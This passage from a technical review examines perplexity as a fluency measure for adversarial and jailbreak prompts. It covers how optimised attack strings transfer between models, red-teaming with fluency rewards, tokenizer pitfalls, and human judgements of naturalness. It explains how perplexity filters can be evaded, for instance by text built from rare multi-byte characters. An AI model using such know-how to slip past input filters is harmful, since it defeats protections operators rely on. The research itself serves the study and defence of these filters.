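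The effect transferred inconsistently. Strings optimised on Vicuna, an open chat model, also worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. The average increase was close to zero on all six models trained for safety with human or model preferences. Strings optimised on either Llama2-7B-Chat or Llama2-13B-Chat didn't work on the other. Two sizes of the same model would probably give a string fairly similar perplexities, so the strings' fluency likely transferred even though their effect didn't.

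Meade and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, a method designed to produce fluent text, and its effect transferred inconsistently too. They measured only the effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether AutoDAN's text was fluent for the other models.

Guo and colleagues had found that the effect transferred much better. They optimised altered texts on GPT-2 and tried them on BERT, whose accuracy on news topics fell from 95.1 to 8.8 percent. But their search produces a distribution of variants, and they drew up to 1,000 for each original, stopping at the first one that fooled BERT. This took 107 attempts on average for the news texts. A single variant would have fooled BERT much less often. Meade and colleagues tried fixed strings on models with safety training, which is a harder test. Neither group reported the perplexity of the transferred text under the new model.

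Al-Lawati and colleagues' data show more directly that similar fluency doesn't imply a similar effect. Successful prompts from Cola-DLM had similar perplexities under Phi-4-reasoning (3.2) and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 (3.5). Yet the estimated chance that a random prompt from Cola-DLM would produce an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was about 1 for Phi-4-reasoning and 0.0004 for Nemotron. Phi-4-reasoning tended to get stuck repeating itself whatever the prompt, and this tendency is unrelated to how well it predicts the prompt's text.

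More fluent prompts weren't consistently more or less effective. Replacing the random strings with generated text made long answers at least twice as likely on two of the ten targets and less than half as likely on five, with smaller changes on the other three. With random strings, GPT-5.4 was about 40 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give an extremely long answer, but with generated text the two were almost equally likely to do so. An estimate of how often a model misbehaves can therefore depend heavily on whether the test prompts resemble real language.

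A prompt could plausibly keep its effect on a new model but lose its fluency, or the reverse, because perplexity averages a model's predictions over the whole prompt, while the effect depends on what the model does next. Safety training, for example, can change the response to a prompt without much changing the probabilities of the words in it. A claim that a prompt is "fluent and transferable" therefore requires measuring both the new model's response to the prompt and its perplexity on it.

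### Crossing scorers with readers

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, ran an experiment close to the one this question needs. They trained one model to write prompts that lead another to produce unsafe text. The reward included a fluency term, the average log-probability of the prompt under the model being tested. They did this separately for Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and TinyLlama, and then tried each trained prompt-writer on the other models. The model under test also computed the perplexity.

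In another experiment, Hardy and colleagues varied the weight on fluency from 0 to 1. They found that training for unsafe output alone raised perplexity, which supports the toy model's assumption that search objectives often favour unnatural text. Running every pair of models at every weight would combine the two experiments. But the conversations last several turns, so each prompt depends partly on the tested model's earlier replies. To isolate fluency, both models would have to score the same prompts.

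A full test would run the same search with each of several scorers, then score every resulting text with every scorer. The target should be a separate model that stays the same throughout, because otherwise changing the scorer also changes the target, as in Guo's method. The test should also vary the strength of the search, through either the fluency weight or the number of steps, and compare texts with equally strong effects.

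Raw perplexities from different models aren't directly comparable, so each result should be ranked among ordinary texts of the same length and type. A control group of ordinary texts with the same score under the search's scorer would show how much two models differ when no search is involved. Four scorers, five strengths and 100 texts for each combination would give 2,000 texts and 8,000 scores. Most of the compute would go to the searches, since scoring that many short texts takes little.

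The toy model gives a prediction for this experiment with the same settings as before. The two scorers correlate at 0.8, and the score from the search's own scorer is held at average. Strength is how far the search lowers naturalness among texts with that score, in standard deviations.

| Search strength | Score under the search's scorer | Expected score under another scorer | Ordinary texts that score higher under the other scorer |
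|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 66% |
| 3 | 0 | −1.2 | 88% |
| 5 | 0 | −2.0 | 98% |

A growing gap would mean the search was exploiting errors specific to its own scorer. If the gap stayed small even for strong searches, the texts might be natural, or the scorers might share the same errors. Only ratings from people could show which explanation was right.

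## What changes when scorer and reader split text into different tokens?

Two language models can assign a text exactly the same probability and still give it very different perplexities, because perplexity is an average over tokens and the models may count different numbers of them. Suppose a text of 40 characters has a total log-probability of −40 under two scorers with different tokenizers:

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
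|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −40 | −40 |
| Number of tokens | 10 | 16 |
| Average log-probability per token | −4 | −2.5 |
| Perplexity per token | 54.6 | 12.2 |
| Perplexity per character | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Scorer B's perplexity is less than a quarter of scorer A's, although the text is equally probable under both, because scorer B divides the same total log-probability by more tokens. Averaging over characters removes the difference, since the number of characters is the same for both scorers.

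A filter's perplexity threshold doesn't carry over from one scorer to another either. For this text, a threshold of 1,000 under scorer A is equivalent to about 75 under scorer B.

### Converting between the measures

Computers store text as bytes. A plain English letter takes one byte, and letters in many other scripts take two or three. Two common measures divide by characters or bytes instead of tokens. For a text with n tokens, c characters, b bytes and a total natural log-probability of log p, they are:

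character-level perplexity = exp(−log p / c)

bits per byte = −log p / (b × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to base 2, so the last measure is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the conversion from token perplexity:

bits per byte = (n / b) × log₂(token perplexity)

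Character-level perplexity is token perplexity raised to the power n/c, where n is the number of tokens and c is the number of characters. In the example, the bits per byte are 10/40 × log₂(54.6) for scorer A and 16/40 × log₂(12.2) for scorer B, both equal to 1.44. In plain English text, each character is one byte, so raising 2 to the power of the bits per byte gives the character-level perplexity.

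These conversions need the token count, so if a paper reports only token perplexity, readers cannot properly compare its result with one from another tokenizer. The conversions also fail for an average of per-text perplexities, because the ratio of tokens to characters differs between texts.

### Why rare characters look predictable

Many tokenizers break a character into its bytes if the vocabulary has no token for it. Suppose a rare character becomes three byte tokens, with negative log-probabilities of 9, 0.5 and 0.5. The model gives the first byte a very low probability, but the other two are fairly predictable once the first is known. The total is 10, so the perplexity is exp(10/3), or about 28, when averaged over the three tokens, and exp(10), or about 22,000, when calculated for the single character.

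The numbers are invented, but real models also find some bytes much easier to predict than others. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models that read bytes directly. These models predicted many bytes with near certainty, and the bytes they found harder to predict clustered near the boundaries of word-like chunks.

Tokenization can reverse a ranking of languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested BLOOM, a multilingual model, on Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Russian had the best token perplexity, even though BLOOM's training data contained very little Russian. BLOOM's tokenizer cuts the unfamiliar Russian text into many small pieces, which makes each piece easier to predict on average. When a tokenizer splits text into single bytes, every Russian letter takes two bytes, and the first is easy to predict because it nearly always has one of two values.

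A filter that averages over tokens is therefore likely to be too lenient with rare characters. A prompt made entirely of characters like the invented one would have a perplexity of 28, well below the 137 that GPT-2 gives "This film is good", so the filter could accept unreadable text and reject a normal English sentence.

Al-Lawati and colleagues averaged over characters because doing so solves this problem. Bits per byte doesn't solve it, although researchers often treat the two measures as interchangeable. The invented character has three bytes as well as three tokens, so averaging over bytes dilutes the surprise as much as averaging over tokens does.

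### What character and byte counts leave uncorrected

Character and byte counts introduce biases of their own when the texts are in different languages. *Apples to Apples?* used 50 small models with GPT-2's design, across ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. Each model learned one language from about 20 million words of a corpus with the same content in every language. The test sentences were also translations of one another, so a fair measure shouldn't depend much on how long the text is in a given script.

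The usual measures depended heavily on how many bytes, characters or tokens the text contained. The rank correlation between bits per byte and the number of bytes was −0.94, so languages that needed more bytes got better scores. The correlation between bits per character and the number of characters was −0.81. Token perplexity had a correlation of −0.93 with the number of tokens, and smaller vocabularies ranked better whatever the language. The total log-probability of a sentence, with no averaging, was the only measure without a significant correlation with any of the three counts. Ten languages is a small sample, but these biases would be expected from the formulas.

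*Apples to Apples?* draws these conclusions about which comparisons are valid:

| Measure | Different tokenizers, same text | Different languages |
|---|---|---|
| Token perplexity | No | No |
| Bits per byte or per character | Yes | No |
| Total log-probability of a sentence | Yes | Yes, if the sentences are translations |

This bias cancels out when two scorers read the same text, because both divide by the same number of characters, but it remains when a filter applies one threshold to prompts in many languages. Chinese carries more meaning per character than English and ranked last on bits per character, so a character-level threshold set on English prompts would probably reject too many harmless Chinese ones. Each language, or at least each script, needs its own threshold.

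A subtler problem remains even for a single English text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, point out that bits per byte is the product of two quantities that both depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

They tested the measure on models that had learned nothing and gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a model needs 15.6 bits per token. If a token covers four bytes on average, that is 3.9 bits per byte. A model that reads single bytes and gives all 256 possible values the same probability needs 8 bits per byte. The larger vocabulary has an advantage because its tokenizer has already learned which sequences of letters are common.

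A larger vocabulary doesn't always help, since each token also takes more bits to encode. The untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. The method of building the vocabulary matters too. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text, also with untrained models.

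Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all three of the following properties:

- Only the true distribution of text gets the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, whatever their tokenizers.
- Untrained models with different tokenizers tie.

Bits per byte does not remove the head start a model can get from its tokenizer. This matters a great deal for judging which model learned more, but less for judging whether a text is fluent for a particular reader, because a model always reads through its own tokenizer and any head start is part of how predictable the text is to that model. The head start does matter when a researcher attributes a gap between two scorers' results to the search that optimised the text. Ranking the text among ordinary texts under each scorer largely removes the head start, because the ordinary texts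 benefit from it too.

Other corrections may disagree with bits per byte. One divides each token's probability by how common the token is. Its proponents reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, but they pooled models of very different sizes, and larger models did better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the effect of model size, the correlation fell to 0.057.

A low score in bits per byte is also a poor reason to choose a model as a scorer. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 models with the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score ranged from −0.30 to 0.02.

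Older advice was to use one vocabulary for every model. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, introduced Paloma, which tests how well models predict text from 546 sources and subjects. They preferred keeping the vocabulary fixed to dividing by bytes, which they wrote only "partially addresses" the effect of vocabulary. They used bits per byte for ready-made models, whose vocabularies they couldn't change. Anyone comparing GPT-2 with a current model as readers can't change the vocabularies either.

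### One text, many token sequences

A vocabulary nearly always allows many ways to cut a text into tokens, although the calculations so far assume that each tokenizer cuts it in only one way. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) give the example of a vocabulary containing "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The word "cab" can then be one token, "ca" and "b", "c" and "ab", or three single letters. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated that the Llama 2 vocabulary allows more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to cut their abstract.

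The model assigns some probability to each of these sequences, and the true probability of the text is their sum. A scorer normally counts only the sequence its tokenizer produces, so the usual perplexity is always a little too high.

The difference is small for ordinary text. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained models on English and German news and estimated the marginal likelihood by sampling other ways to split each text into tokens. Using this estimate lowered perplexity by about 0.3 percent on English news and by up to 1.9 percent on abstracts of scientific papers, which were less like the training data.

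Chirkova and colleagues developed a method, usable with any tokenizer, to estimate a text's total probability across all the ways to split it into tokens. They applied it to GPT-2 and BLOOM. Using this total instead of the probability of the standard split usually lowered the bits per character by less than 0.5 percent. For GPT-2, the reduction was 0.3 percent on news, 1.6 percent on tweets and 2.0 percent on transcribed speeches. Long, rare words seem to cause much of the difference. In Wikipedia text, the standard split accounted for more than 99.9 percent of the estimated probability for 90 percent of the words, but less than half for a few, such as "semiaquatic" and "temnospondyls".

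Some strings are much more extreme. Geh and colleagues found that the standard split of "Hypnopaturist", "Hyp-nop-atu-rist", had only 0.04 percent of the string's probability, while "Hyp-no-patu-rist" had 99.5 percent. Summing over all the splits would make the string about 2,500 times as probable as the standard split alone, and would reduce its perplexity over four tokens to about a seventh. Optimised text often contains odd fragments, so the correction could be larger there than in news or Wikipedia articles.

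*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) notes that studies disagree about whether non-standard token sequences matter. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measure different things. Geh and colleagues found that longer generated texts were more likely to contain a non-standard cut somewhere, especially in code and languages other than English. But if a model departs from the standard cut at one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token text has only a 37 percent chance of being standard throughout, yet summing over all the cuts would lower its perplexity by only about 0.1 percent.

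Geh and colleagues also proved that calculating the exact sum is intractable in general, so researchers have to estimate it. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* that the usual sampling method often greatly underestimates the sum. The published differences may therefore be too small, though Pohl and colleagues agree that the standard sequence holds most of the probability. Much of the rest belongs to almost standard sequences, such as those with one token split in two. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences gives a lower bound on the sum with little computation.

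### Why some searches need a shared tokenizer

Different tokenizers also limit which scorer a search can use. Many searches rely on gradients, which estimate how the objective would change with a different token at a given position. If a separate model supplies the fluency term, its gradient has to use the same positions and vocabulary as the target's. In the example at the start of this section, one model has 10 positions and the other has 16, so a search cannot add their gradients directly.

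Thompson and colleagues therefore set the same condition as Guo and colleagues: a separate scorer must share the tokenization of the model under study.

Requiring the scorer to share the target's tokenizer makes it a less independent check on the text. Models with the same tokenizer often come from one developer and are trained on similar data, so they probably share more errors than unrelated models do. A larger model from the target's own family may be a better scorer, but a good score from it is weaker evidence that the text will be fluent to a model from another family.

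A search doesn't need the scorer and reader to share a tokenizer if it only compares finished candidates. It can turn each candidate into ordinary text, which any scorer can then split with its own tokenizer. TextGrad does this when it uses GPT-2 to choose among its successful outputs. But the scorer then can't guide the choice of individual tokens, so the search may have to try many more candidates. Filters don't have this problem because they work on finished text. Even a simple model of two-word frequencies built with one tokenizer can screen prompts for many target models.

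### When tokens don't survive as text

Even if the scorer and target share a tokenizer, the target may not receive the tokens that the search chose. A search can work directly on tokens, but a user or program usually sends the result as text, and the target's tokenizer then cuts it again. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, give examples from GPT-2's tokenizer:

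| Original tokens | Text | Tokens after cutting the text again |
|---|---|---|
| th + e | the | the |
| tha + n + ks | thanks | thanks |
| Th + ing | Thing | T + hing |
| Th + inging | Thinging | T + hing + ing |

The last sequence gets longer because the tokenizer applies a fixed list of merge rules, which doesn't always produce the fewest possible tokens. In all four cases, the search would have measured the perplexity of a sequence that the reader never receives.

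Splitting the same word into different tokens can change its score greatly. Cao and Rimell studied words that occur more than once in a document. In news text, a word's average negative log-probability was 4.19 the first time it appeared and 2.59 when it reappeared as the same tokens. When it reappeared with the same spelling but different tokens, the average was 16.69. The model apparently had trouble recognising the repeated word.

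The standard token sequence for a text is usually the most probable one, so retokenizing the text should lower its perplexity more often than it raises it. But the effect the search found may have depended on the original tokens. Pohl and colleagues cite evidence that models cope well with major changes in how their input is tokenized, so the effect may often survive. This probably varies by language, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports uneven robustness. However, a search selects for unusual responses, and average robustness is weak evidence about those.

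Vieira and colleagues check a token sequence by turning it into text, tokenizing that text again and seeing whether the same tokens come back. They also changed models to give zero probability to sequences that fail this check. On a standard set of news sentences, this lowered the average log loss per sentence from 201.0 to 199.1 bits for the smallest GPT-2, and from 161.5 to 160.1 bits for Llama 3.1 8B. The improvement is small because the models already gave such sequences little probability. A fluency penalty should therefore steer a search away from most of them, but a search with a weak penalty or none could still return them.

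A text that passes this check on its own can still be split into different tokens when it becomes part of a longer prompt. Biderman and colleagues warn that tokenizing two pieces of text separately may not give the same tokens as tokenizing them together. For example, when "Hi," is followed by two line breaks, GPT-2's tokenizer makes both breaks a single token, but if the word "I" comes next, each break becomes a separate token. To measure how fluent a text is for its reader, a researcher has to put it in its final context and tokenize the whole prompt with the reader's tokenizer before calculating the score.

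## Do people find natural what the scorer finds fluent?

Researchers ask people which text seems natural, or time them as they read it, because people don't assign probabilities to sentences. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked people about sentences from a search that changed words without lowering the probability one model gave them. The result is the closest thing to a direct answer, and it is that people mostly don't find natural what the model finds fluent.

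### Making two models disagree

Golan and colleagues compared nine language models. The two simplest, a 2-gram and a 3-gram model, use counts of how often two or three words occur in a row. Two others, an RNN and an LSTM, are older kinds of neural network. The other five (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2 XL) are transformers, the design behind most current language models.

A hundred native English speakers saw two eight-word sentences at a time and chose the one they would be more likely to come across in speech or writing, which is close to asking which is more natural. Each model's predicted choice was the sentence with the higher total log-probability. Perplexity would have given much the same results, because adjusting for the number of tokens improved the predictions by only about one percentage point on average.

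Some of the pairs were random sentences from Reddit. Others were real sentences chosen because two models disagreed about which was more probable. For the rest, Golan and colleagues synthesised sentences by this procedure:

1. Take a real sentence and two models, one to accept the new sentence and one to reject it.
2. Pick one of the eight words.
3. Search a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that most reduces the rejecting model's probability for the sentence. The accepting model's probability must not fall below its value for the original.
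4. Move on to another word, and stop after eight failed attempts in a row.
5. Start again from the original with the two models' roles reversed.

For example, the search began with "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". It arrived at "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys" when ELECTRA was the accepting model and GPT-2 the rejecting one, and at "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling" when the roles were reversed.

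This is close to the toy model's search, in which one scorer sets a fluency limit while the search optimises something else. But here the search minimised probability under another language model, which pushes towards unnatural text almost by design. Golan and colleagues also made 100 sets of sentences for each pair of models and showed people only ten, chosen because the models disagreed strongly about them. An ordinary search, such as one for a prompt that activates a neuron, might reduce naturalness less.

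### What people chose

On the random pairs, two models agreed about which sentence was more probable 84.5 percent of the time on average. All nine models predicted people's choices better than chance, with no significant differences between them. None did significantly worse than a prediction based on what other people had chosen, so these pairs alone gave no reason to distrust even the 2-gram model.

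On controversial pairs of real sentences, GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people's choices best and the 2-gram model did worst. On controversial pairs of synthetic sentences, the RNN and the two n-gram models did far worse than chance, and only GPT-2 was not significantly worse than a prediction based on other people's choices. GPT-2 also predicted people's choices best over the whole dataset, but there it was significantly worse than the prediction based on other people's choices.

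GPT-2 still made some very large errors. This is one of its worst, with the log-probabilities from each model:

| Sentence | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can reach his stories on an instant. | −64.92 | −59.98 | 10 |
| Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope. | −40.45 | −90.87 | 0 |

The difference under GPT-2 is 24.47, so GPT-2 gave the antelope sentence about 4 × 10¹⁰ times the probability of the plainer one. Averaged over the eight words, the antelope sentence has a perplexity of about 157 and the plainer one about 3,300. RoBERTa favoured the plainer sentence, as people did, by an even larger factor. The search widened the gap under GPT-2 from both ends, since it also chose the plainer sentence's words to lower that sentence's probability. Neither sentence is good English, so people were choosing the less strange one.

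The comparison with the original sentences is more relevant to a fluency limit. Every model predicted people's choices worse than chance when it had rated the synthetic sentence at least as probable as the original. When GPT-2 rated the synthetic sentence that highly and the 2-gram model rated it less probable than the original, people chose the synthetic sentence only 22 times out of 100.

In one of these pairs, the search turned "I always cover for him and make excuses" into "We either wish for it or ourselves do". GPT-2 gave the two sentences nearly the same log-probability, −36.46 for the original and −36.15 for the new one, so a limit based on GPT-2 would treat them as equally fluent. All ten people chose the original. The 2-gram model also gave the original a higher probability, by a factor of about 4.5 million. It predicted people's choices worst in the experiment overall and GPT-2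 predicted them best, but the order was reversed for this pair because the search had kept the sentence's probability from falling under GPT-2 and not under the 2-gram model.

Some synthetic sentences were good English. RoBERTa gave nearly equal probabilities to "This is why I will never understand boys" and the same sentence with "kiss" in place of "understand". All ten people chose "understand", though the "kiss" version is also good English. In another pair, the search turned "Sit at the front and break your neck", a real Reddit sentence, into "Stand near the cafe and sip your coffee", and all ten people chose the new one. The below-chance results therefore show that the search usually made sentences less natural, but not how unnatural they became.

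At least nine out of ten people made the same choice in 67.6 percent of the comparisons between a real and a synthetic sentence, compared with 52.2 percent for pairs of randomly chosen real sentences. This agreement makes the models' errors hard to attribute to noisy ratings.

Golan and colleagues also looked for simple features that might explain the errors. In pairs of synthetic sentences, GPT-2 was more likely than people to favour the sentence whose words had little relation in meaning. The antelope sentence fits that description, but the difference is an average, so it doesn't explain any particular case.

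### A shortcut that passed on ordinary sentences

A follow-up experiment compared two ways of scoring text with the same model. For gap-filling models such as BERT, a popular shortcut is to hide one token at a time and add up the log-probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens. Golan and colleagues used a slower method that starts with every word blank, fills in the whole sentence in many orders, and averages the results.

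On random real sentences, the shortcut predicted people's choices at least as well as the slower method. The researchers then synthesised pairs of sentences that the two methods ranked in opposite orders, and showed them to 30 new people. In one pair, the shortcut with BERT gave "Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone" a higher score (−22.84) than "I found so many in things and called" (−55.14). All 30 people chose the second sentence, and the slower method also scored it higher.

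This has a similar cause to the problem with rare characters. A long word often consists of several tokens, and each is easy to guess when the others are visible. The shortcut therefore gives high scores to strings of long, unrelated words. Real sentences are almost never like this, so a test on them didn't reveal the problem.

### How far the experiment reaches

The sentences were all English and eight words long. A longer prompt gives a scorer more context, which might expose odd wording, but it also gives a search more words to change. The judgements were relative, so they don't show what share of the sentences a person would reject on sight. The models differed in training data, size and design, so the experiment can't show why GPT-2 did best. Its size may have helped, since the version used has 48 layers, while BERT has 24.

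The models all date from 2022 or earlier, so it remains unclear how a current model would do. Their age matters less for GPT-2, which researchers still use as a scorer. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) includes newer models, though not optimised text. In that study, 126 native speakers compared 500 pairs of sentences that differed in the order of their phrases, and rated which sounded more natural on a seven-point scale. Scores from GPT-2 and OLMo 7B followed the ratings most closely, ahead of Llama-3 and Mistral. Versions trained to follow instructions often did worse than the base versions.

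Scorers also do well on pairs that linguists write by hand, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a single error. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the difference in a model's surprisal (a word's negative log-probability) between the two sentences strongly predicts people's judgements of grammaticality. As with the random Reddit pairs, no search has adjusted these sentences to suit a scorer, so good results on them are little evidence of how scorers do on text that a search has optimised.

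Asking a model in words whether a sentence makes sense can also give misleading answers. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024), instruction-tuned models asked this way rated implausible sentences more favourably than people did.

### Readable text with a high perplexity

Scorers also make the opposite error, giving poor scores to text that people can easily read. In the example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, adding one letter to "This film is good" greatly raised its perplexity under GPT-2. A person would probably notice the extra letter but still understand the sentence. Typing errors are common in ordinary writing, so the sentence isn't especially unnatural either.

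The same paper has data on whole datasets. The researchers' own method, Charmer, changes a classifier's verdict by inserting, deleting or replacing a few characters. TextGrad replaces whole words and selects for low perplexity under GPT-2. The table shows the average number of character changes each method made to fool BERT, and the perplexity of the results under GPT-2:

| Texts | Charmer, characters changed | Charmer, perplexity | TextGrad, characters changed | TextGrad, perplexity |
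|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1.5 | 569 | 21.6 | 335 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 1.1 | 999 | 10.0 | 360 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 1.6 | 987 | 10.0 | 532 |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 1.9 | 154 | 30.0 | 182 |
| News (AG News) | 3.7 | 161 | 55.4 | 298 |

On the first three datasets, text with one or two altered characters has a much higher perplexity than text with several altered words. Yet TextGrad's changes are often more serious for a reader. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite its developers' finding that 56.5 percent of its altered texts differed in meaning from the original.

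The order is reversed for the news texts. They are much longer, so a single misspelling has less effect. A perplexity filter is therefore most likely to reject a text for a harmless typing error when the text is a short message.

The number of changed characters is only a rough guide to what people would notice, because a typo in a key word can be worse than a well-chosen synonym that changes more characters. The paper also has no human ratings of these texts. Still, some of them clearly have low perplexity but are hard to read, and others are the reverse. This is true even without counting the likelihood trap, in which people dislike the most probable sentences.

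### When people re-rated text that had passed automatic checks

Researchers had seen a similar problem with other automatic checks before GPT-2 became a common scorer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two methods that swap words for synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. Both use numerical measures of similarity to keep the meaning the same, and their developers had reported that the results were grammatical and wouldn't make readers suspicious.

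Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker also detected that 38 percent of the changes introduced errors. In one example, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick".

The wording of the question matters in such studies. Earlier researchers often asked people how similar the two texts were, but Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. A good human rating is therefore weak evidence of naturalness unless the raters were asked to judge it.

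The researchers then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added the grammar checker to the search. People found the new texts less noticeable and closer in meaning to the originals, but the success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent, because most of the earlier successes had depended on changes that people wouldn't have accepted.

These checks measured meaning and grammar, so the result isn't direct evidence about perplexity, but it shows how much a search can gain from a lenient threshold that nobody has compared with human judgement. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, who asked people about word-replacement methods newer than these two and concluded that the changes were still perceptible in practice.

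### Do larger scorers track people better?

If GPT-2 makes such errors, a larger scorer is an obvious remedy. Thompson and colleagues support this idea with their observation that larger scorers led to more understandable prompts, though they did not measure the effect.

Research on reading times seems to suggest the opposite. People tend to spend longer on less predictable words, so psycholinguists test how well a model's surprisal predicts the time spent on each word. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) ran this test on 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories by pressing a button for each word, and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

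Oh and Schuler first predicted reading times from simple features such as word length and position. They then added each model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved. Within every model family, each larger model improved the prediction less than the next smaller one. Larger models had lower perplexity on the same texts, so lower perplexity went with worse predictions of reading times.

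The errors were concentrated in names, other nouns and adjectives, where people slowed down more than the larger models' surprisal suggested. A large model has been trained on enough text to give a high probability to a name that most readers don't expect. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), most models of contemporary size fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and then got worse. The paper attributes the worse fit mainly to the huge amount of training data.

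Larger models can fit human reading data worse even when they haven't seen the test passages. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, trained three new models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage in five reading datasets. The larger models still fitted worse on all five. Deliberately training the models on the passages strengthened the effect, so memorisation can exaggerate it. However, the largest new model had only 162 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't rule out a bigger role for memorisation in models hundreds of times that size.

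The finding may extend beyond reading times. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same pattern for brain scans.

### Reading time is a different question

*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) argues that these studies looked at only part of each model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its probabilities usually come from the last one. The researchers also calculated probabilities from the earlier layers of 21 models. Surprisal from the inner layers of larger models fitted human data as well as, or better than, surprisal from smaller models.

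The best layer depended on what people were doing. For one set of stories, the researchers had both button-press reading times and results from the Maze task, in which a person sees two words and has to pick the one that plausibly continues the sentence. The table shows how much surprisal from different layers improved the predictions, with higher numbers for a better fit:

| Layers | Reading time | Time to choose in the Maze task |
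|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Middle fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

The stories were the same, but the pattern is reversed. Early layers fit the quick process of moving from one word to the next, while late layers fit a decision about whether a word makes sense. In another dataset, though, the last layers fitted eye movements best too. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites later work that found a similar split, in which shallow layers fitted ordinary reading and deeper ones fitted difficult grammar.

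A perplexity score comes from a model's last layer. Large models' scores fit reading times poorly, but this is weak evidence against using a large model as a scorer, because choosing a plausible word in the Maze task is much closer to judging naturalness than spending more or less time on a word.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that the fit is poor because reading times mostly reflect simple local statistics. A reader typically spends less than a quarter of a second on a word before moving on, which leaves little time to take in the full context. In eye-tracking data from 470 people, a word's frequency, alone or given only the word before it, generally correlated more strongly with reading time than statistics over longer sequences did. The Pythia models' predictions fitted reading times best at about the point in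 training when they most resembled these simple statistics.

Word-pair statistics are among the best predictors of how long people look at a word, but the 2-gram model was the worst of the nine at predicting which controversial sentence people would find more likely. It uses only pairs of adjacent words, so it can't detect whether a whole sentence is coherent. The materials explain part of the contrast, since the reading studies used ordinary prose and Golan and colleagues used sentences chosen to expose errors. Even so, a model can predict reading times well but judgements of naturalness badly, and the reverse is presumably possible too.

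Both findings about large scorers can therefore be true. If a news story mentions an obscure official, a large model may assign the name a high probability while a reader slows down at it. That mismatch counts against the model in a reading study, even though the sentence is natural. A search may also produce a string of words that fit together in pairs but make no sense as a whole. A small scorer may rate such a string as fluent while a larger one gives it a poor score, so a search that uses the larger scorer will tend to return text that is easier to understand.

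This explanation fits the evidence, but none of these studies measured it directly. The ratings of phrase order also give little support to the idea that larger models are always better, since GPT-2 did about as well on them as OLMo 7B and better than Llama-3. To settle the question, researchers would need people to rate text produced by the same search with scorers of several sizes.

Such a test might also reveal a new kind of error, in which the search fills a prompt with references that score as fluent but are obscure to almost everyone. This could happen because a large scorer is trained on far more text than any person has read, so it can predict rare names and specialist phrases.

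## What does it cost to let a small model screen text for a larger one?

A language model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, therefore needs less than 0.2 percent as much computation per token as a model with 70 billion. A company can use GPT-2 to score every prompt before passing it to the larger model, at almost no extra cost.

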